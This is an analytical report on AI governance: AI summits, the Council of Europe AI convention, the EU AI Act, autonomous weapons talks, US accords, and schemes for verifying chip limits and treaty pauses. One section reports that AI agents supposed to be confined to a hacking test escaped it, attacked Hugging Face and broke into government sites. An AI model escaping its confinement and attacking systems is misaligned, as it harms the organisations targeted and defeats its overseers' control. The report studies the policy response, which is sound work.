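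KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that wealthy countries have agreed in principle that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency would go to WHO. But they oppose requiring researchers to register and sign contracts to use virus sequence data, because this would slow research. For example, a scientist who studies how a virus enters cells may need to combine its sequence with data on human proteins from open databases.

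James Love, who heads the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed putting the conditions on products instead. Anyone could use the data, but a company would need a contract on fair access before it could sell the resulting vaccine in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network replies that countries lose their bargaining power once the company has the data, and that it could refuse to sign years later. Her objection is strongest for small countries, because a company can do without their markets. A company would find it much harder to ignore a large group of countries that all refused sales without a contract.

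The United States left WHO and is not taking part in these talks. KBIA reports that the country is signing deals with individual countries. Some of these deals provide health aid in exchange for data on germs. Suerie Moon, a global health specialist in Geneva, thinks the deals could undermine the common system. They offer governments money now, while the vaccines offered under the annex would come in a future emergency.

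WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported in November that members still aimed to finish the annex by May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began. The crisis got governments to negotiate, but it also made some of them less willing to compromise, because countries can draw opposite lessons from a disaster that affects them differently. Moon says that countries in the global south have bitter memories of COVID-19 and want firm guarantees, while richer countries remember how quickly open data led to a vaccine.

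*Is global governance fit for crisis?*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, distinguishes an institution's ability to keep working during a crisis from its ability to reform. Members could at least change the health regulations quickly once they agreed, because the power to change them already existed, but they had to create the new treaty from scratch.

### What can make reform possible without a crisis?

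If a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for strengthening a treaty, other conditions must help explain why some efforts succeed and others fail. Six seem plausible, and each has at least one success and one failure to compare.

Affordable substitutes made it easier to limit HFCs and sulphur. Power companies could clean their smoke, buy coal with less sulphur or switch to gas. Shipping has no clean fuel priced close to oil, which helps explain why the levy on ships' emissions has stalled. But substitutes solve only the problem of cost. The inspection protocol for biological weapons failed because inspection seemed dangerous or pointless to the United States, even though most governments say they have no use for such weapons and so should lose little by giving them up.

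Having only a few decisive states can help when all of them want a deal. The INF Treaty, with its unusually intrusive inspections, needed agreement between only two governments. But New START, which also had only two parties, depended entirely on each of them and was lost. The European air convention grew stricter with about thirty members, so a small number of states is not essential.

Agreed measurements can settle arguments about who is causing harm, as EMEP's did in Europe. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network is at least as impressive, but the treaty is still not in force. Measurement seems to work much better on governments that doubt the facts than on those that accept them but dislike the rule.

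The 2024 health amendments could bind most of the world within sixteen months because they did not need every country to ratify them. The shipping levy also had a fast procedure, but it stalled before the adoption vote. An easy procedure therefore helps most with changes that few governments strongly oppose.

Payments brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol, but the promise of vaccines has not yet had the same effect in the pandemic talks. The ozone fund gives factories money before they change their equipment, so a government can see the money. A promise of vaccines in some future emergency is harder to trust, especially after COVID-19. Payment also does nothing if it goes to states other than the main opponents. The shipping draft included money for developing countries, but its main opponents were the United States and several oil exporters.

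Governments strengthened trade rules without a disaster by putting countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. When the WTO began in 1995, the United States and the European Union left the old GATT and offered their trade commitments only through the new organisation. A country that wanted to keep benefiting from those commitments had to accept the whole package, including binding rulings. The incentives may be reversed for the pandemic agreement, since a country can share its data with Washington and receive aid without joining anything.

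A simple count of these conditions predicts little, as a comparison of HFCs with shipping shows. The HFC amendment had substitutes, a way to track production, payments and a future trade ban, but many states had to ratify it. The shipping levy had reliable fuel records, a fast amendment procedure, a planned fund and port inspections that would also cover ships from countries outside the treaty. Each therefore had four of the six conditions, but only the HFC amendment succeeded. One difference was that HFCs had cheap substitutes. Another was that the United States helped lead the campaign for HFC limits but threatened governments that supported the shipping levy.

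Determined opposition from a powerful state may therefore matter more than whether there has been a crisis. A disaster can end such opposition, as reports of dying forests did in West Germany. But the United States still opposed a binding amendment on nuclear safety after Fukushima, and it left the World Health Organization despite COVID-19.

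## Are international rules on AI getting harder or softer?

The United States also opposes global rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and most companies that build the most capable systems are American. When Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said his country would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Governments have still made many AI agreements since 2023, but nearly all are voluntary. The European Union has the firmest rules, and in 2026 it tightened some and postponed others.

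### What became of the summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. The promise was unenforceable but fairly precise.

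The texts then became vaguer. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the agenda had widened to jobs, energy and investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it was voluntary and very general.

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain lost control of the AI summit series as more governments took an interest without sharing its focus on safety. A small group of founding countries can protect a strict rule from later members, but the Bletchley summit created no such rule, so each new host could set its own agenda.

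In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither covers military uses, and the panel may summarise research but not prescribe policy. Chatham House warns that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that seeking consensus tends to weaken its agreements. The panel could still make some facts harder to deny, as shared pollution measurements did in Europe. But it depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose, while the European scientists had their own monitoring stations.

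### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May.

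According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified it but is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them members. If all four did so on 15 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

The treaty's duties are strict for public authorities and looser for most companies. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), each party must address the risks from private AI but may choose how. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine has said it will take other appropriate measures. Parties will report to a conference, and no court will rule on their conduct. An amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it, which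 is the hardest to use of the amendment procedures that Bélanger and Morin surveyed.

The EU gave up very little by ratifying the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then declared that it would carry out its duties towards companies through its own AI Act, which it had passed two years earlier. The convention did not prevent the EU from postponing part of that law about ten weeks after ratifying.

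### Europe tightens one rule and delays another

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from systems with a particular risky use. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The rules apply to foreign companies that do business in Europe, much as port inspections apply to foreign tankers that dock.

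Most large developers have agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the law. Chatham House rightly calls the code contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure, but a company that rejects the code still has to obey the law.

However, a revision in force since 27 July delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for others, a delay of a year. From 2 December 2026, the same revision also bans AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

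The EU could pass both changes by a qualified majority, the same procedure that let it tighten its carbon market over Poland's objections. Majority voting can therefore make rules easier to weaken as well as to strengthen.

### What Geneva put off until 2028

The talks on autonomous weapons have the best chance of producing a new treaty that reaches beyond Europe. These weapons use sensors to select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, but governments have not agreed on any limits specific to them.

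Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every decision needs consensus. In 2023 they told an expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The UN secretary-general and the head of the Red Cross had just asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suspected that the group's three-year mandate was meant to keep the subject out of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

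The experts agreed on a set of elements on 4 September 2026. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft had risen from over 40 to over 70 during a single week of talks, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. About as many had supported the first resolution on the subject in 2023, but that was mainly a request for a report from the secretary-general.

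The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, WFTV reports. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Several formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected over procedure.

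Early on 21 November, countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to two more years of work. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the text uses a softer verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", while other reports give it as "elaborate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The hardest decision, whether to make the instrument binding, is therefore postponed until 2028.

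The convention has 128 members, so if all the supporters of binding rules belong to it, a two-thirds rule would have needed only 86 of their votes. A protocol under this convention binds only the states that accept it, so the opponents didn't need a veto to avoid being bound. They presumably expected others to judge them by a binding rule even if they didn't accept it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". That is generous, although drafting an instrument goes further than listing its elements. Even if members adopt a binding protocol in late 2028, it will take effect only after twenty states accept it. The protocol on blinding lasers took two years and nine months to enter into force after its adoption. At that pace, limits on autonomous weapons would begin in summer 2031.

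Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines. But several European countries have recently left the landmine ban because they feel threatened by Russia, as ThePrint notes. States that fear an attack may be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons while Russia keeps them.

### Washington's promises from companies and from China

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the American government prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The Associated Press titled its report on the accord *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

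The accord has since become more precise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, companies can choose their own auditors, and a company that misses a deadline faces only embarrassment.

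Four days before the companies signed, the US announced a new dialogue with China on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. The two governments were to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed further aims, including sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

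Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The details of the incident channel were still undecided that day. The US had just tightened limits on China's access to AI technology, and China was threatening to retaliate.

Bessent described the most specific promise from Shenzhen the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024, but only about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise is much broader, but it is vague. In the wording quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control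 AI In Military Situations* (2026), AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody has defined "major". Within hours of Bessent's interview, the Geneva conference ended without a commitment to binding rules, which the United States had opposed.

### Grading the instruments

The table grades each instrument on the three dimensions of legal hardness (obligation, precision and outside judgement) and on verification and penalties. The grades are rough judgements of the rules as written.

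| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Outside judgement | Verification | Penalty | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit declarations | None | Low | None | None | None | Softer since 2024 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | Low | None | None | None | New, without duties |
| Council of Europe convention | High, once in force | Low | Low | Low | None | Harder, but four ratifications short |
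| Autonomous weapons talks | None yet | Medium | None | None | None | Slightly harder |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | High | Medium | High | High | High | Harder since August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | High, once they apply | High | High | Medium | High | Softer, through delay |
| White House accord | None | Medium | Low | Low | None | More precise since December |
| US–China dialogue | None | Low | None | None | None | New |

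Every instrument that includes both the United States and China scores "none" for obligation and for penalty. The EU's rules impose obligations and penalties, but few of the leading developers are based in the EU, and its power over the others depends on their wanting European customers. The Commission has held its new powers for only four months, so its high grade for verification is based on what the law allows it to do rather than on its record.

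### Did the escaped agents change anything?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents run by OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). They were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking skills. Veja also reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and that similar reports from other laboratories followed.

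By early December these incidents had produced no binding international rule, but they seem to have influenced the voluntary measures. The companies in the White House accord agreed to announce controls that stop models from reaching "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which closely matches what the agents had done. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing is also specifically for incidents.

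It is too early to conclude that the attack on Hugging Face will not lead to harder rules. The quickest earlier treaty reform to follow a shock took fourteen months, and fewer than five months passed between the attack and the accord's December meeting. But there are reasons to expect little change. Nobody is known to have died, and the reported harm fell mostly on American organisations, so China had no comparable reason to change its position. The US government could also deal with American companies on its own. And the only treaty talks with a decision due that autumn concerned weapons that commanders use deliberately, which is a different problem from a program that escapes a test.

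### Leicht's case that prevention has stalled

Leicht wrote before these incidents, but his argument helps explain the weak response. He thinks governments are very unlikely to agree on serious rules before powerful AI causes them trouble, and he gives three main reasons.

One obstacle to a binding international agreement on AI is that none of the major powers needs one. The United States can regulate its companies at home. Verification would also expose models and training methods that both Washington and Beijing treat as strategic secrets, a trade-off Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Smaller powers have little to bargain with, and the leading powers may suspect them of trying to catch up.

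Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht points to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He argues that governments that understood the stakes would have fought hard over their tier, and few did.

Leicht's third reason is that opinions change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. Once chatbots made AI famous, heads of government took over from the specialists, reopened earlier compromises and almost abandoned the law. An international agreement could take years, so he expects its terms to lose support before anyone signs.

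He recommends preparing for narrow deals after the fact. Experts should draft short, separate measures that leaders could adopt in an emergency, and more governments should learn enough about AI to take part. His models are the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which came only when the arms race had become too expensive for Britain, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He acknowledges that hurried deals can be bad and that the Iran agreement did not last.

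The events of 2026 mostly support him. The incident channel is narrow, bilateral and reactive, much as he predicted. The shipping levy follows the same pattern, in which technical compromises fail once leaders notice what a rule would cost. The autonomous weapons draft is a partial exception because it gained supporters as its subject became more prominent, but they did not include the United States or Russia, whose consent he would say matters most.

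In his naval example, governments could check compliance once they wanted a treaty, because battleships were easy to watch in the shipyard. But a sudden wish to limit AI would not by itself give governments a way to check compliance with an AI treaty.

### Could national audits come first?

On a more hopeful view, governments are building the parts of an international system at home. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to test an AI model. California has a disclosure law for advanced AI, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release. In November 2024 it joined institutes from eight other countries and the EU in a network that has run joint tests.

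In aviation, governments that disliked American safety assessments accepted a common international audit. An AI developer that has to satisfy regulators in the EU, the UK and California separately might likewise ask for one set of tests. Evaluators would also gain experience useful for a treaty, as seismologists did before the nuclear test ban.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because American regulators could stop a foreign airline from adding flights, while most public agencies, according to Chatham House, rely on what AI developers report or on access that the developers grant voluntarily. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the largest laboratories spend in a week. The United States, which had the largest aviation market, also imposed the strictest checks in aviation, but its government is now trying to prevent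 individual states from regulating AI. The EU has rules on AI, but Chatham House finds that other countries have not copied them.

The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord could partly make up for this if they use common tests and publish their results. If each company keeps its auditor's report private, other governments will learn as little as they did from the first aviation audits, which were confidential.

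## Could an AI agreement be verified and tightened fast enough?

A binding limit on AI would need checks that work even when a government is trying to cheat. A private audit of an American company would do little to reassure the Chinese government, and the US government would be unlikely to accept a Chinese company's own report. Because AI systems improve within months, governments would also have to revise the limit far more often than they revise most treaties.

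### Counting chips and checking their work

Most proposals start with computer chips, because inspectors can count them. To train a powerful AI model, a company runs large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

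Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre because so few companies are involved in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

They would then have to check what the chips do there, and make sure nobody has a secret data centre elsewhere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, describe six layers of verification that could do both. They think each layer could eventually work on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely.

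| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | A supplier or owner might tamper with the chip |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have examined copies the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, for instance, and a trusted computer repeats some of the declared work | Someone must estimate how much power each job should take |
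| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | It is hard to prove the findings to anyone else |

To verify a limit on training, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that each data centre keep a register of its chips' activities and show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden training run. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the other 360,000 chip-hours are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations. Two months of unaccounted chip-hours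 would be enough for a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in one of the treaty drafts, so inspectors would need to account for more than 95 per cent at a centre of this size.

Inspectors can test the register by repeating a random sample of the jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If 1 per cent of the entries are false and inspectors repeat 300 jobs, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. A competent cheat would try to write false entries that pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

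A cruder method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside could serve customers but would be nearly useless in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

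A treaty might also require safety tests before a model's release. Inspectors would have to check that the model a company submits for testing is the one it later sells. The company could run both the tested model and the sold one inside a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code approved by both sides. To monitor all later use, inspectors would also need to know where every copy is, so the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would have to stay inside guarded data centres. The tests themselves are still immature, and passing one doesn't prove that a model is safe.

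### What could start now

Inspectors could visit data centres almost immediately, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists power monitoring, trade data and cloud companies' records among the methods ready for use. But it says on-chip meters, mathematical proofs of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches are still being researched, although a treaty would need these most.

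Baker and colleagues similarly expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be available first, and warn that states could get around most of the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one device, a tamper-resistant processor that engineers could attach to existing chips. In November 2024 they thought one version would probably take less than two years to design and test. By April 2026 this type of device was still at the research stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

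Progress on other problems has been faster. Many verification schemes need a processor that both governments trust, which is hard to arrange when each suspects the other of hiding flaws in the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without such a processor. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out whether the recorded activity broke a rule.

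As Scher and Thiergart emphasise, physical access can often make up for missing technology. But ongoing access to the chips could also expose strategic secrets, as inspections can in arms control. Better verification devices could make an agreement more reliable, and also more acceptable because inspectors would learn less.

Export controls offer a way to practise verification. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips and wants to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections of foreign data centres and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies rent out, and suggests that the experience could later support an international agreement. Unlike in the seismologists' trials before the nuclear test ban, one country would be imposing these checks on others.

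### Why hidden chips are the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked which part of an agreement would fail first if dangerous AI needed fewer chips. They concluded that governments could probably still supervise declared data centres and track new chips, but would struggle to find chips that were already hidden.

Much is still unknown about where the world's advanced AI chips are and who owns them. The research group Epoch AI identified the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but not the other 4.5 million or so, including 1.1 million attributed to China as a whole. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could certainly find more. But they would know less about small sites than large ones, because small sites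 employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed in the bookkeeping example, a site with about 1,000 of these chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. So a government could break a strict limit in a building that satellites might miss, and do so within a month.

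The problem gets worse as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years and 16 in just under six. Sixteen H100s cost around half a million dollars in 2025 and fit easily into an ordinary office.

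Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research too, so that the number of chips needed falls more slowly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might enforce such a rule. They could look for forbidden methods whenever a company trains a model on monitored chips. This would catch a state that does research in a small secret data centre and then trains in a large declared one, but not a state that does both in secret.

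### Gan's model of a pause

Inspectors have to detect a breach while other countries still have time to respond. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries to show how that time might shrink. In his main scenario, one country is six months behind the other, and both stop improving their AI but continue research on making it safe.

If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs twelve months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and there are fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. The leader therefore has a response window of twelve months to discover the breach and act.

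The window shrinks even if nobody cheats. Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months and that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. A follower that breaks the pause later therefore starts with more chips and catches up sooner.

| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months until it draws level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
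| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless. Inspectors who always need ten months to find a breach would catch one in time at the start of the pause, but too late a year into it.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his example, a country receives a benefit of 2.5 if both countries pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond. A country that keeps waiting while the other advances receives only 0.6, so if it discovers the breach in time, it prefers to restart its own programme and receive 1.0. The cheat then also receives 1.0 instead of 3.2.

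If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 on average. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating is no better than complying once p reaches 32 per cent. Gan measures the strength of monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a continuing breach. With a response window of w months, the chance of at least one detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w.

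Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and pays 27 × m for monitoring, so it won't accept an m above 1.5/27. Cooperation is possible only when

0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 1.5/27

The two limits meet when the window is 6.9 months. In the example, the follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. By then, the countries need about 74 per cent more monitoring than at the start to keep cheating equally unattractive. After that, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

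| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart after discovering a breach | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

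Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months is when the model stops applying, which doesn't necessarily mean that cooperation fails. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so a country that started cheating after month 31.8 couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

### How far to trust the dates

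Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on choices that no data can settle. He invented the values for the benefits and the cost of monitoring. Several of the technical figures, including the twelve-month catch-up time, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that the time available to respond to a secret advance by the leader stays fixed at twelve months. If that time shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

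The example treats a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's calculations, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final stage of development first. Cheating therefore gives the follower a decisive advantage only if it can use its temporary lead for something important, such as a military attack. A government that cares only about who finishes first has less reason to fear that a follower will cheat.

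The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets, which probably makes cooperation look easier than it would be. Even with enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of escaping timely detection. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for, even at the start.

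Greater fear of AI doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep. If governments believe that racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, as in the simulated scenario, the leader may prefer falling behind to restarting the race. The follower would know this and could cheat without fear of a response. In Gan's calculation, safety research makes the threat to restart believable after about six months, and cooperation can then hold, but only until month 10.4.

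The model's main lesson, which is more reliable than its dates, is that the window shrinks because computing power keeps growing. An agreement that also slowed the supply of chips would make the window shrink more slowly. Koopmanschap and Barten found caps on chip production in only two of the eight proposals they compared. Such a cap would be expensive, since hospitals, banks and many others use the same chips, but without one the pause in Gan's example needs more and more monitoring.

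### What thirty months would mean for AI

The ozone treaties often serve as a model for gradual reform, and their early progress was quick by diplomatic standards, with the first limits on CFCs coming 30 months after the Vienna Convention. By comparison, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every four months.

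If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles 7.5 times in thirty months, growing about 180-fold. AI that could complete a one-hour task when governments signed a framework convention could complete a task of more than four working weeks by the time they signed the first protocol. Limits written for the earlier systems might be irrelevant to the later ones.

The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. It is about 1,000 with a doubling every three months and about 20 with one every seven months. The trend may slow if chips, electricity or money run short, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Few tests consist of tasks that take weeks, so researchers can't easily check whether the trend continues that far. A system that can work 180 times as long also isn't necessarily 180 times as dangerous. It might cross a dangerous threshold after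 two doublings, or still lack some essential skill after seven.

The comparison also uses the slowest part of the ozone case. Under the later adjustment rule, new limits took effect about eight months after governments agreed to them, which is long enough for two doublings, or a fourfold increase. That is still a lot of change, but a treaty could be designed to allow for it.

### Three designs for a treaty

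Published drafts differ mostly in how much they would restrict on the first day. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a computing-power threshold only under supervision. Public AI safety institutes would test each large model during development, and private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

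This treaty would not halt any AI development until somebody found a reason to halt it, which should make it easier to accept. The institutes could also revise the threshold without a new treaty. But they would have to recognise danger in time, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests can't certify a system as safe. Experts also disagree on the threshold. The proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

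The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt dangerous development at once. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would probably destroy humanity if companies built it with present methods. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

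Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the speed in the earlier examples, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit but almost five years to reach the upper one. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and could adjust the limits. Members would respond to breaches with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further if those failed. The halt might last for decades.

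MIRI argues for acting early on the grounds that a dangerous model is much harder to control after someone has trained it, because governments then have to supervise its use as well. The draft has serious drawbacks. The researchers say it would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and forgo useful inventions. They describe its numerical limits as best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign.

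A framework convention could avoid some of this delay by stating in advance how its limits will change. None of these drafts would update fully automatically, but most of the elements exist. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have governments review the threshold yearly, and one pair of researchers suggests every couple of months. Others recommend that a framework convention on AI list its planned protocols at the outset, with negotiating dates.

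Suppose the first limit is 10^25 operations and a technical annex lowers it each year to a third of its previous level, to match estimated efficiency gains. The limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. It would keep tightening unless governments agreed to loosen it. This reverses the usual effect of a veto, as the World Trade Organization's rule on dispute rulings did.

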